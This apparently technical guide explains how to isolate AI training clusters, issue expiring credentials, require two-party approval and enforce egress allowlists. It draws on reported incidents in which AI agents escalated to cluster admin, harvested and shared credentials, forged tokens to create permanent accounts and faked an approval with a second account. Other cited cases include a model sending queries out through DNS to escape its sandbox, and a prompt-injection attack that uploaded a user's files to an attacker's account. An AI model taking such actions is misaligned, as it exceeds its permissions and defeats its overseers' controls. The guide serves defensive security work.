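Idle accelerators are expensive, so companies like to have several teams share one pool. Namespaces separate the teams' permissions but not their machines. The scheduler may put a pod that runs untrusted code on the same node as one that has a checkpoint loaded, and an attacker who takes over that node can read both.

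The Kubernetes project advises keeping powerful pods away from untrusted ones. The usual tool is a taint, a mark on a node that repels every pod without a matching toleration. Anyone who writes a job can add the toleration to it, so an admission policy has to limit which tolerations each namespace may use. Large training runs are easier to separate because they generally fill whole nodes. Small experiments and evaluations share machines, so administrators can reserve a group of nodes for each level of sensitivity and rebuild nodes before moving them to another group.

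Separate clusters are safer still, but they leave capacity idle and add control planes to maintain. *Kubernetes RBAC Security Pitfalls*, by the security consultancy Certitude, recommends separate clusters on separate nodes for anyone who needs to isolate teams, and otherwise a careful design that accepts some remaining risk. A reasonable compromise for a frontier developer is to share one cluster among teams allowed to see the same weights and use a separate one for model-generated code and cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's practice seems to go in this direction. Its February 2026 report lists isolation between environments of different sensitivity among the company's controls, though it describes this as network segmentation and does not mention clusters.

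Developers who rent their machines also depend on how well the provider separates its customers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests rented GPU clusters, reported "some security horror stories" from its latest round of tests in *Most neoclouds suck at security*. The firm offers a free program that checks a customer's own cluster for problems, a sensible first step before putting model weights on it.

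Separating clusters contains a breach only if no single credential gives access to all of them. At Hugging Face, an agent used a compromised worker's service account to read a secret belonging to the company's Kubernetes access management tool. With that secret, the agent could list about 54 Kubernetes destinations, and it obtained administrator-level access to read a cluster's inventory. OpenAI found that the agents had administrative and host-level access across several clusters less than 13 hours after they first ran code in a single pod.

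## Expiring credentials for people and services

On 10 July 2026, one of the agents OpenAI was testing found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. According to OpenAI's incident report, the agent confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face's platform and then posted the credentials where other agents could get them. If the credentials had expired an hour after issue, almost certainly none would still have worked when the agent found them.

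People and programs need different arrangements for expiring credentials. A person can explain why they want access and wait for a colleague to approve it, but can also fall for a forged login page. Programs can renew their credentials every half hour without interrupting anyone, though they cannot use a hardware key or justify a request.

### A request to read model weights

Suppose Alice, the researcher from the job-submission example, needs to open a checkpoint of an unreleased model because the training loss jumped overnight. Alice has no standing access to it, meaning no permission that the account holds all the time. In a typical design, the request goes like this:

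1. Alice signs in on a company laptop with a hardware security key. The login page sends a random challenge, and the key signs it with a secret that never leaves the device and works only for that site's domain. A forged page on another domain gets no usable signature.
2. Alice names the checkpoint, asks for four hours of read access and gives a justification, preferably with a link to the ticket for the failed run.
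3. The access service checks that Alice is eligible to ask and notifies the approvers that the policy names. Alice cannot be one of them.
4. An approver signs in with a different hardware key, reads the request, and then agrees, refuses or shortens the period.
5. The service records the decision and creates a grant with an end time.
6. Alice's tools exchange the grant for a storage token that lasts an hour, and renew the token until the four hours are up.
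7. The grant lapses. If Alice needs more time, the process starts again.

Kubernetes role bindings have no expiry date, so an access service that adds Alice to a role has to delete the binding later. If the deletion fails, Alice keeps the access, and nobody notices because nothing has broken. It is safer to write the end time into the credential and have the storage service check it on every request. A fault is then more likely to cut access off early than to extend it.

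Jobs that Alice started during the four hours can also outlast the grant. A pod running under a service account with access to the weights keeps that access for as long as it runs, which may be a month. The access service should therefore treat permission to use such an account as access to the weights, and either stop the jobs when the grant ends or require someone to approve them separately.

### AccessManager and two-party control

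In 2024, OpenAI described AccessManager, a service it built to send each access request to the approvers named in a policy. Policies can be strict or flexible depending on the resource. Access to storage that contains model weights requires multi-party approval. Access to sensitive resources expires after a set period unless someone renews it. OpenAI did not publish the length of that period or the number of approvers.

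When a user searches for a resource, AccessManager also uses a language model, GPT-4 at the time, to suggest roles that would give access to it. OpenAI wanted to reduce reliance on broad, generic roles by steering people towards specific ones. The user checks the suggestion when making the request, and approvers check it again if the role's policy requires approvers.

This seems a sensible use of a model because it can only suggest a role. The likely failure is that it suggests one somewhat broader than the task needs, and a busy approver accepts it because the system proposed it. The model also can't suggest a narrow role that nobody has written. Administrators can look for both problems by comparing the permissions people received with the ones they used. Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI now also uses models to search continuously for overly privileged identities,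 among other weaknesses.

Anthropic calls its equivalent two-party control. As of May 2025, any employee who needed access to model weights had to authenticate with a physical security key, provide a justification and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expired automatically. In February 2026, Anthropic described the control as also covering "other sensitive resources". It redacted a detail about the control, citing public safety, but cited intellectual property for a redaction in the same place in its April report.

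Both companies were still removing standing access in 2026. Anthropic wrote in August that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. OpenAI wrote the same month that it had reconfigured its research environment to reduce standing privileges. Neither company gave before-and-after figures. Some standing access is unavoidable, since the service that stores checkpoints must be able to read them at any hour. Some may also have come from exceptions, because Anthropic's list of remaining work in 2025 included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls".

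An auditor needs both the approval records and a list of every account that can read the weights without requesting access.

### Sessions, devices and source networks

Once Alice has signed in, her laptop holds a session token, and anyone who copies it can act as Alice without her hardware key. In February 2026, Anthropic described three controls that make a copied token less useful.

Privileged cloud identities must re-authenticate every hour. This session limit is separate from the length of an access grant, so someone with a four-hour grant might need one approval and four logins. The limit gives a thief little time to use a stolen session, but engineers already find it quite annoying. Much shorter sessions could backfire, because people who touch their security key dozens of times a day stop paying attention to what they are signing in to.

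Anthropic allows only company-managed devices that it has explicitly approved to authenticate to systems containing weights. Companies commonly implement this control by giving each laptop a certificate whose private key is stored in a security chip, so copying the disk does not copy the key. The control does little against malware running on an approved laptop, because the malware's requests come from an approved device.

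Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources if they come from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. This is meant to make a stolen token useless on an attacker's own machines. Administrators can set this rule in the cloud provider's access policies, so that it applies to the storage account itself and does not depend on any software in the cluster. They have to account for traffic that the provider's own services send on a customer's behalf, which may arrive from unexpected addresses, and the exceptions for it tend to be broad. The check also does not stop an intruder who works from inside the approved network, which is where a model that escapes its sandbox starts.

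OpenAI's logins run on Microsoft's Entra ID, which can detect anomalous logins and require further verification when someone starts a session that looks risky.

The website ai.rud.is lists ten controls from the August 2026 Risk Report. Five concern how people get access: two-party approval, hardware keys, approved devices, hourly re-authentication and source networks. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, so at least one of these five has a caveat the public cannot see.

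### How a program proves what it is

The old way to give a program an identity is to generate a key and copy it into the program's configuration file. Anyone who reads the file can impersonate the program. Storing the key in a vault leaves a similar problem, because the program needs another secret to open the vault.

Attestation avoids this by checking facts about the machine and the process that a program cannot easily choose for itself. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming programs in this way, and SPIRE is the software most closely associated with it. A SPIFFE name looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://cluster.example/training/trainer`. A training program would obtain and use one as follows:

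1. An administrator registers a rule. For example, any pod in the `training` namespace that runs as the service account `trainer` gets the name above.
2. When a node starts, the SPIRE agent on it sends evidence of the node's identity to the SPIRE server. On a rented machine this may be a document signed by the cloud provider, and on bare metal a signature from a security chip. The server verifies the evidence and gives the agent its own certificate.
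3. The training program connects to the agent through a local socket, without a password. The agent asks the operating system which process is on the other end, asks the kubelet which pod that process belongs to, and compares the answers with the registered rules.
4. The agent creates a key pair and asks the server to sign a certificate for it, valid by default for one hour. It passes the certificate and the private key to the program, and neither has to touch the disk.
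5. The program connects to the checkpoint store. Each side sends its certificate and signs part of the exchange with its private key, and each checks the other's signature, issuer and expiry date. This is mutual authentication. The store then looks up the program's name to decide whether it may write there.
6. When about half the certificate's lifetime has passed, the agent obtains a new certificate and key and sends them to the program. This is rotation, and it repeats for as long as the program runs.

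All of this depends on the node's operating system reporting accurately, so an attacker with root on the node can impersonate the workloads there. If each registration rule applies to a particular group of nodes, the attacker gets only the identities that belong on that group. Many installations instead use one rule for all nodes in the cluster because it is simpler, and then an attacker with root on even the least important node can obtain the identity of the checkpoint store.

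Servers usually check a certificate only when a connection opens, so a connection can stay up long after the certificate has expired. Services that handle weights should therefore close connections after a fixed time and make the other side authenticate again.

### Kubernetes tokens and access to the cloud

Kubernetes has its own, simpler mechanism called bound service account tokens, which replaced an older kind of token that never expired. When a pod starts, the kubelet requests a token from the API server. The token specifies the pod, its service account, the intended recipient and an expiry time. The kubelet writes the token to a file in the container and replaces it once 80% of its lifetime has passed. The API server stops accepting the token soon after the pod is deleted.

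A token's usual lifetime is one hour, but Kubernetes by default makes the tokens it adds to pods valid for up to a year so that old programs that read the token only once keep working. The kubelet still replaces the token file about every hour, which makes the tokens appear short-lived. An auditor can check the actual lifetime by decoding a token and reading its expiry time. Administrators can switch off the extension once they have fixed the old programs, or request a token with an explicit lifetime in the job's own settings.

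A pod can also use workload identity federation to exchange its token for a cloud credential, which removes the need to keep a cloud key in the cluster. The cluster publishes the public keys that verify its tokens, and an administrator configures a cloud role to trust a particular service account on that cluster. The pod sends its token to the cloud provider, which checks the signature, recipient, service account name and expiry time. If the token passes, the provider returns a credential that typically lasts about an hour.

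| | Kubernetes bound token | SPIRE certificate | Federated cloud credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | API server | SPIRE server | Cloud provider |
| Typical lifetime | 1 hour, or up to a year by default for automatic tokens | 1 hour | About 1 hour |
| What a thief must copy | The token | The certificate and its private key | Usually the token or keys in one file or response |
| Best suited to | Calls to the API server | Calls between internal services | Cloud storage and other cloud services |

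AI companies sell the same arrangement to their customers. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes a service that replaces fixed API keys with short-lived credentials issued on request. According to Molleti's *Anthropic Just Killed the API Key*, the service accepts identities from Kubernetes and SPIFFE/SPIRE, among others. Because this is a customer product, it isn't evidence of how Anthropic's own clusters authenticate to their storage.

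Federation grants access by name, and someone else can sometimes take over a name. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes an attack of this kind that Tal Skverer of Astrix Security calls Sub:jugation. Services such as GitHub Actions issue tokens for all their customers from one shared issuer, and each token carries the name of the customer's repository. If a company deletes a repository but leaves a cloud role that trusts its name, an attacker can register the name again and obtain valid tokens for the role. A cluster with its own issuer is safer because outsiders cannot register names on it, but someone who can create namespaces could still recreate a deleted one and inherit its cloud access. Administrators should remove the trust rule before they delete the repository or namespace it refers to.

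### Services that check each other

In August 2026, Anthropic listed "requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating" among the results of a security effort that began in April. This most likely means mutual authentication. Anthropic did not name the technology, say how many services it covers or describe what a service does after identifying a caller. That last detail matters because a checkpoint store that authenticates every caller and then serves all of them is hardly safer than before.

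Google's 2017 paper on Application Layer Transport Security describes the protocol that protects calls between its internal services. The protocol ties each identity to a service rather than to the machine it runs on, so the scheduler can move the service without changing who may call it. According to Google's overview of its infrastructure security, the owner of a service can also list which other services may communicate with it. SPIFFE follows much the same idea but uses standard certificates, so a company can adopt it without Google's scheduler or protocol.

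Service identities alone don't stop people from using a service to reach data they aren't allowed to see. Suppose an internal dashboard may read every checkpoint, and Alice uses it to request one that she may not see. The request carries the dashboard's valid credentials, so the checkpoint store returns the checkpoint. Security engineers call the dashboard a confused deputy. Google's design addresses this by sending a short-lived ticket that identifies the end user along with the request, so that the store can check both the dashboard and Alice. Molleti expects confused deputy bugs in Anthropic's customer product, because federation identifies a workload but not the user it is acting for.

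AI agents make this more pressing, because one agent may act for many researchers. A log that contains only the agent's identity would not show which employee's task led the agent to open a file. Anthropic noted in April 2026 that Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, was occasionally given relatively sensitive internal access.

### Storing the secrets that remain

Some secrets cannot be replaced with short-lived credentials, such as the key for an outside service that does not support federation, or the private key of the cluster's own certificate authority. OpenAI keeps credentials and other secrets in key management services, which store them outside the programs that use them. Role-based access control limits which workloads and users can retrieve or change them. OpenAI also restricts who can create or trigger its infrastructure build pipelines, because a pipeline can read the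 secrets available to the build service.

Kubernetes has a built-in object for storing secrets such as passwords, but by default it leaves them unencrypted in the cluster's database. Administrators should encrypt them with a key held in an external key management service. Otherwise, anyone who obtains a database backup can read every secret in it.

How a program receives a secret also matters. Many programs get secrets from environment variables, which any code in the same process can read and which often end up in crash reports. On 11 July 2026, an agent published a dataset file that made a Hugging Face server return its local files when it processed the data. One of them was the file in which Linux lists a process's environment variables, and it contained credentials for Hugging Face's production environment. The agent obtained these before it had run any commands on the server. If the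 secrets had been in a mounted file instead, the agent could still have read them by guessing the path, but that would have been harder because the file listing environment variables is in the same place on every Linux machine.

The best way to protect a secret is to keep it out of reach of untrusted code. Anthropic tells outside testers to keep a model's API keys outside the sandbox in which the model works. The usual method is a small proxy that takes each request from the sandbox, adds the key and forwards the request. Code in the sandbox can still misuse the proxy, but only while the code is running there, and the proxy can limit which requests it forwards.

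### How much time a thief has

If a credential lasts for a period *L* and is equally likely to be stolen at any moment in that period, the time it has left when stolen is spread evenly between zero and *L*, with an average of *L*/2. The chance that it still works a time *t* after the theft is 1 − *t*/*L*, or zero if *t* is longer than *L*.

| Lifetime | Average time left when stolen | Chance it still works six hours later |
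|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 99.7% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 75% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | None |

The last column shows why short lifetimes work so well against accidental leaks. Someone who searches old logs, backups or public datasets for credentials usually finds them days or months after a program wrote them there, when short-lived ones have already expired.

Early renewal makes the averages somewhat worse because credentials in use have more time left. SPIRE replaces a one-hour certificate after about 30 minutes, so the one in use has between 30 and 60 minutes left, or 45 on average. A one-hour Kubernetes token is replaced after 48 minutes, so it has 36 minutes left on average.

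Half an hour is still long enough to steal a model's weights, since copying 2 terabytes at 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. Short-lived tokens must therefore be combined with the source-network check, which stops a thief from using a token from another network, and with limits on outbound traffic.

Short lifetimes help much less against an intruder who stays on the host. The intruder can read each new token as the kubelet writes it, or request a certificate from the SPIRE agent just as the real program does. An intruder who leaves after ten days keeps access until the last credential expires, which takes on average about half an hour with one-hour tokens, or 45 days with a 90-day key unless somebody revokes it. Expiry makes it possible to lock an intruder out quickly after detection, but it doesn't help detect the intruder sooner.

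The same limit applies to coding agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) reports that BeyondTrust's Phantom Labs found a flaw in OpenAI's coding agent. The agent's containers used short-lived GitHub tokens, but an attacker who injected a command into a container could have read them.

An intruder can also use a short-lived credential to create a permanent one. In June 2026, agents at OpenAI sent a forged administrator token to an old renewal function in an internal package service. The service failed to reject the token's invalid signature and returned a valid token. An agent then used the valid token to create a permanent user account, which would have remained after the token expired. Creating accounts, keys and trust rules should require separate approval, and every new one should trigger an alert.

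Expiring credentials offer little protection if people can exploit a flaw to get new ones. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key for models they were not supposed to use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route had been open for several weeks and that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out. ai.rud.is adds that the contractors did not reach any model weights. A key that expired after an hour would probably have made little difference, because the contractors could have got another one while the flaw was open.

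### Shared accounts and approvals by habit

When many users share a credential, it is hard to tell who did what, even if the credential expires. Before the July 2026 incident, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the internal package service. Investigators can sometimes tell users apart by network address or time, but on a cluster where pods come and go, an address may belong to a different job an hour later. Each run of an agent should therefore have its own identity, linked to the person who started it.

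Almost all the benefit of two-party approval depends on the approver's attention, which fades as people get used to saying yes. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over Alice's account and an independent 1% chance of taking over the approver's. If the approver catches every bogus request, the attacker needs both accounts, and the chance falls to 0.01%. If the approver agrees to 90% of bogus requests without looking closely, the chance is about 0.9%, barely below the 1% with no approver.

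Anthropic has reported this kind of habit among employees using its coding agent, which asks them to approve certain commands before it runs them. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that this review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought this was likely because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious, so users become less careful. A majority of users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically. Requests for access to weights are rarer and more serious, so approvers may well be more careful with them, but most of these requests will be legitimate too.

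The most useful remedy for careless approvals is to require approval less often. If researchers need approval for every small dataset, approvers will rush through requests for model weights as quickly as the rest. Each request should also show the approver anything unusual about it, such as that the researcher has never opened this model before or is asking at three in the morning. The security team can occasionally send a fake request to see whether anyone refuses it. It can also track approval times, since a median of four seconds means that approvers are granting at least half the requests without reading the justifications.

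The second party must also be a person other than the requester. In the UK government test, Claude Mythos 5 used another account it controlled to fake an approval for its own code change. An access service should accept approvals only from accounts tied to a named employee and a hardware key, and never from an automated account.

### Emergency accounts

Companies keep emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, so that someone can still get in and fix the problem if the identity provider fails or a bad policy locks everyone out. Because these accounts must work when the normal checks do not, they are especially attractive targets for attackers.

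A reasonable arrangement is to keep two emergency accounts that nobody uses day to day, each with a hardware key in a separate safe. Any login should immediately alert people outside the team that holds the keys. The team should test the accounts a few times a year, because people often discover during an emergency that an emergency account has never worked. It should also replace the credentials after each real use.

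On Kubernetes, the emergency credential is often a client certificate that puts its holder in a group whose members bypass all permission checks. Kubernetes cannot revoke an individual certificate. If someone copies one that lasts a year, administrators can only invalidate it by replacing the certificate authority, which disrupts the entire cluster. It is better to keep the authority's signing key locked away and use it in an emergency to issue a certificate that expires after a few hours.

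### Identity outages and long training runs

Short certificate lifetimes make training depend on the identity service. If the SPIRE server goes down, one-hour certificates renewed at half their lifetime start to expire after 30 minutes, and after an hour none are valid. With 24-hour certificates, the team would have at least 12 hours to repair the server, but a stolen certificate would stay valid for 18 hours on average. Many clusters can handle this tradeoff by giving the long lifetime to services that hold nothing sensitive and the short one to anything that can read weights.

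The server that issues credentials should run in several copies, outside the cluster that needs it to start. Programs should renew their credentials at slightly different times so that the server doesn't receive thousands of simultaneous requests after an outage and fail again.

If the kubelet replaces each pod's one-hour token every 48 minutes, a 90-day training run needs about 2,700 renewals per pod, or 2.7 million across a thousand pods. If one renewal in a million fails permanently, the run will lose a pod this way two or three times on average. Because the accelerators exchange their results after every step, one missing pod can stop all the others until the job restarts from a checkpoint.

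The more common fault is that a program reads its token only at startup. The job trains normally for an hour, then fails the next time it tries to save a checkpoint. Engineers under pressure tend to fix this by issuing a token that lasts for the whole run, which recreates the problem of the 90-day key.

The better solution is to separate the permission from the credential. Somebody approves the run's access to its storage for 90 days, and the job renews an hourly token under that approval. An administrator can withdraw the approval at any time. The program has to reread its token file or use a library that does so. If a renewal fails, the program should keep the model in memory and try again before it gives up. Kubernetes allows tokens that expire after ten minutes, so a team can find most faults in rereading or renewing tokens in an afternoon by running a small job with ten-minute tokens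 before starting the large one.

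## Blocking outbound traffic except to approved destinations

An egress allowlist is a list of the outside destinations that machines in the cluster may contact. The network blocks connections to everything else. This is meant to stop a thief with a valid credential for the checkpoint store from sending the weights out of the cluster, and to stop a model that has taken over its node from reaching anyone else's systems.

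Blocking outbound traffic works regardless of why a program is sending data. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent a malicious prompt. The prompt instructed the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that only limits on the environment work in such a case, including an egress control that blocks the upload.

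OpenAI and Anthropic both say they block outbound traffic by default. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research environment allowed traffic only to "specific predefined Internet targets" and that it worked to keep the list short. Anthropic reported the same default for its computing clusters in August 2026. Neither company published its list.

### Building the list

Most clusters start out allowing all outbound traffic. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies* documentation, a pod may open any outbound connection until an administrator creates a policy that covers it. Blocking everything at once would stop most jobs on such a cluster, so administrators first need to find out which destinations the jobs connect to.

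To decide which destinations to approve, administrators should record the cluster's existing outbound traffic. The cloud provider's flow logs show addresses, ports and the amount of data. The logs of the cluster's DNS server, which turns names into addresses, show which names the pods looked up. Administrators need both because thousands of websites can share one address at a content delivery network. The recording should cover at least one large training run from start to finish, including a restart after a failure, since some connections occur only then. It will also capture any traffic from an intruder already in the cluster, so administrators shouldn't approve a flow just because it appears in the logs.

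Administrators should sort outbound connections by whether jobs need them. A job must be able to save its checkpoints, but it can usually get packages from an internal copy instead of connecting directly to a public package site. Many libraries also report usage statistics or check for new versions, and nobody at the company needs those connections. Some connections will have no explanation, and administrators should investigate these before blocking them, because the block may destroy the evidence of what they were.

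**Private links can replace internet routes.** A private link gives a cloud service an address inside the customer's network, so a job can use the service without any route to the internet. OpenAI uses private links extensively to keep its allowlist short. A link to storage should lead to a single account, because some private routes lead to the provider's whole storage service and let a job write to another customer's account. Allowing `*.blob.core.windows.net`, the domain for Azure storage accounts, causes the same problem, because it also covers any account a thief opens.

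Administrators should also switch off the storage account's public address, or a stolen key will still work from outside. They should treat the private links as routes for outbound traffic too. During its response to the July 2026 incident, OpenAI deleted the private links between its research containers and the service they used to reach web content.

It is safest to block outbound traffic by default. Some firewalls can log what a rule would have blocked without blocking it, and a week or two in this mode will catch most mistakes in the rules. Jobs that run model-generated code are a sensible place to begin because they carry the most risk and usually need few connections.

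**Approve exceptions one at a time.** An exception should be narrow enough that a reviewer can tell what it is for. A record might look like this:

```yaml
destination: data.example.org
port: 443
methods: [GET]
workload: research-alice/dataset-import
reason: weekly download of a public protein dataset
owner: alice
approved_by: network-security
expires: 2027-03-01
```

Each exception to the allowlist has an expiry date and an owner, a person who can say whether the job still needs the connection. On the expiry date, the system removes the exception unless the owner has requested an extension and someone has approved it. Owners tend to renew out of habit, so the request should include how much traffic used the exception. An exception that carried no traffic in three months can probably be removed.

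Operators should test that forbidden connections fail. People often skip this step because nobody complains when a forbidden connection succeeds. The test depends on which controls enforce the allowlist.

### How Kubernetes network policies behave

This policy blocks all outbound connections from the namespace of Alice, the researcher from the earlier examples:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
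kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: block-egress
  namespace: research-alice
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
```

The empty `podSelector` covers every pod in the namespace. The policy lists no permitted destinations, so it allows no outbound traffic, not even to the DNS server. The first symptom is usually that jobs can't find any service by name.

Administrators then add policies that permit particular connections. A pod may open a connection if any policy that covers the pod permits it, regardless of the policies' order. As with RBAC, no rule can forbid what another allows, so a single policy that permits everything reopens the namespace. Anyone who can create network policies in a namespace can therefore remove its egress block, so Alice's role should not include that permission.

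The Kubernetes API server stores these policies, but a network plugin, the component that connects pods to each other, has to enforce them. If the plugin does not support network policies, the API server still accepts the policy above without an error, but the policy blocks nothing.

The destination in a policy can be a group of pods, a namespace or a range of IP addresses, but not a domain name. This works for a storage account with a fixed private address but not for a public website whose addresses change every few hours. Allowing the whole address range of the website's content delivery network would also allow traffic to every other customer of that network.

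The Kubernetes documentation describes several smaller gaps:

- A pod can always exchange traffic with the node it runs on, whatever the policies.
- The rules reliably cover TCP, UDP and SCTP, the protocols that carry most traffic. For others, such as the ICMP messages that `ping` sends, the behaviour depends on the plugin.
- A pod may start unprotected if someone creates it before the plugin has processed a new policy, and the Kubernetes API gives no sign of when the plugin has finished.
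- A changed policy may or may not cut off connections that are already open, so administrators should restart the affected pods after removing a destination.
- New namespaces start without any policy. The system that creates namespaces should add the block at the same time.
- Kubernetes has no built-in log of blocked connections.

### What each kind of control can see

Network plugins, outbound proxies and cloud firewalls can fill some of these gaps. They differ in how much of a connection they can inspect and in who could switch them off.

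| Control | What it can see | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes network policy | Pod labels, addresses and ports | Anyone who may edit the policies or choose a pod's labels; an attacker with root on the node |
| Domain-aware policy in the network plugin | The same, plus the names a pod looks up; the content of requests if it can decrypt them | The plugin's administrators; an attacker with root on the node |
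| Outbound proxy on a separate machine | The requested domain and the amount of data; the account, method and file if it decrypts | The proxy's administrators; an attacker who finds a flaw in the proxy |
| Cloud firewall | Addresses and ports, and often the domain; usually the node, seldom the pod | Cloud network administrators; an attacker with their credentials |

Network plugins commonly enforce domain-aware policies by monitoring DNS. When a pod looks up an approved name, the plugin records the address in the answer and temporarily permits connections to it. Because the filter still acts on addresses, the pod may be able to reach an unapproved site that shares the address. KodeKloud's *Kubernetes Networking Deep Dive*, a set of course notes, adds that some plugins can filter individual web requests. This requires reading the requests, which encryption normally prevents.

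OpenAI uses Isovalent, a network plugin built on the open-source Cilium, according to Cisco, which sells it. Isovalent applies rules to a workload's identity instead of its address, so the rules still apply when a pod moves, and it records which workloads communicated. Cisco writes that there is "no realistic way to bypass" the enforcement, because it takes place in the Linux kernel. That may be true for code that stays inside its container, but not for an attacker who becomes root on the node, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Root can remove rules that the node's own kernel enforces, so a cluster needs at least one filter that nobody can change from a node.

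An outbound proxy can enforce the allowlist. Jobs send their connection requests to the proxy, which checks each one against the list before connecting. Without decrypting the traffic, the proxy can identify the domain but not what the job does there. Decryption lets it distinguish downloads from uploads, but also gives it access to the contents of every request, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. Decryption also breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate.

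Cloud firewalls that filter by domain often read the domain name that a program sends unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection. Because the program chooses that name, malicious code can send an approved name while connecting to a different address, unless the firewall looks up the name itself and checks that the addresses match.

A good arrangement combines these controls. Kubernetes policies let pods reach the proxy and a few internal services. The cloud firewall accepts outbound traffic from the proxy and drops any that comes directly from a node. The firewall rule is essential because Kubernetes policies cannot force traffic through a common gateway.

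### A training job with four destinations

Suppose Alice's training job needs to look up names, save checkpoints, install packages from an internal mirror and send telemetry, the measurements that show whether the run is healthy. With the block in place, an administrator adds this policy:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: trainer-egress
  namespace: research-alice
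spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: trainer
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:                                # name resolution
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
  - to:                                # checkpoint storage
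    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.20.0.5/32}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 443}
  - to:                                # package mirror
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.20.0.6/32}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 443}
  - to:                                # telemetry collector
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.20.0.7/32}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 4317}
```

A job that spans several pods needs another rule so that they can reach each other. In the DNS rule, `podSelector` has no hyphen in front of it, so a destination must both be in the `kube-system` namespace and carry the DNS label. With a hyphen there, the rule would permit every pod in `kube-system`, as well as any pod in Alice's namespace that has the label.

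The policy lets the job do much more than train a model, even though none of the four destinations is on the internet.

| Destination | What the job needs | What else the permission may let it do | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name resolution | Addresses of internal services | Send data to an outsider inside the names it looks up, and read the replies | Answer for internal names only and forward nothing |
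| Checkpoint storage | Write its own checkpoints and read the latest one | Read, overwrite or delete other runs' checkpoints; create links that let others download them | A credential for one folder, without deletion or link creation |
| Package mirror | Download approved packages | Upload files, leave messages for other jobs, make the mirror fetch an outside address | Read-only access with a separate identity for each job, and no fetching on request |
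| Telemetry | Send numbers such as the training loss | Hide text in labels and log lines; read other teams' data; reach the collector's administrative functions | A collector that only receives, with a fixed list of measurements |

A job can send data out of the cluster through DNS lookups, which few people expect because the job only contacts an internal server. If that server doesn't know a name, it normally queries the server responsible for the domain. An attacker who owns `attacker.example` can have the job look up `secret-text.attacker.example`. The cluster's DNS server then sends the query, including the secret text, to the attacker's server, which can return a message in its answer.

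One of OpenAI's models used DNS in this way on 20 September 2026. According to *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the model had to identify a person from biographical details and clues from a blog. Its search tool found nothing, and it could not find the answer through other search engines. It then found that the environment's DNS service could still reach the outside, and used it to query an external chatbot. It sent a question about the capital of France, received "Paris", and then sent the clues, but never identified the person. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports that this happened during reinforcement learning and that OpenAI then paused work with tools on its most capable models.

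A DNS name can have at most 253 characters. If an attacker encodes data in letters and digits that DNS transmits intact, and leaves room for their own domain, each lookup can carry about 140 bytes. A 14-kilobyte training recipe would need about 100 lookups, and 2 terabytes of weights would need about 14 billion. DNS is therefore a poor way to steal weights, but it is adequate for sending secrets, credentials and instructions.

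### An approved domain and someone else's account

The same thing happens with public services, with worse consequences because anyone can open an account. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, a product in which its model works on a user's files inside a virtual machine. The egress allowlist had to include `api.anthropic.com` because the product cannot work without Anthropic's API.

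The attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with the model. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The model followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file service with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist. The user's files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account, although the sandbox had worked as designed.

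Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", whereas it previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. A program allowed to contact a domain can use every function available there. The Cowork entry, for example, allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

Anthropic's fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the API. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the session token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so the attacker's key no longer works. It also blocks headers that would make the server fetch something for the job. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

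A training cluster can use the same idea with a proxy on a separate machine, which would be safer if an attacker took over the job's own machine. If the proxy removes any credential the job supplies and adds the company's own, uploads can only go to the company's account. The proxy needs careful review, since Anthropic found that its hypervisor and gVisor were dependable but its home-made allowlist proxy failed.

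Limiting a destination to downloads can still let data out, because a download request contains a web address, and the address can contain data. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's workloads packed an entire web page, including a script, into a very long address and had a public screenshot service open it. The script sent requests to other websites and wrote the responses on the page, and the workload then read them from the screenshot. It did this with publicly available tools that fetch or display web pages.

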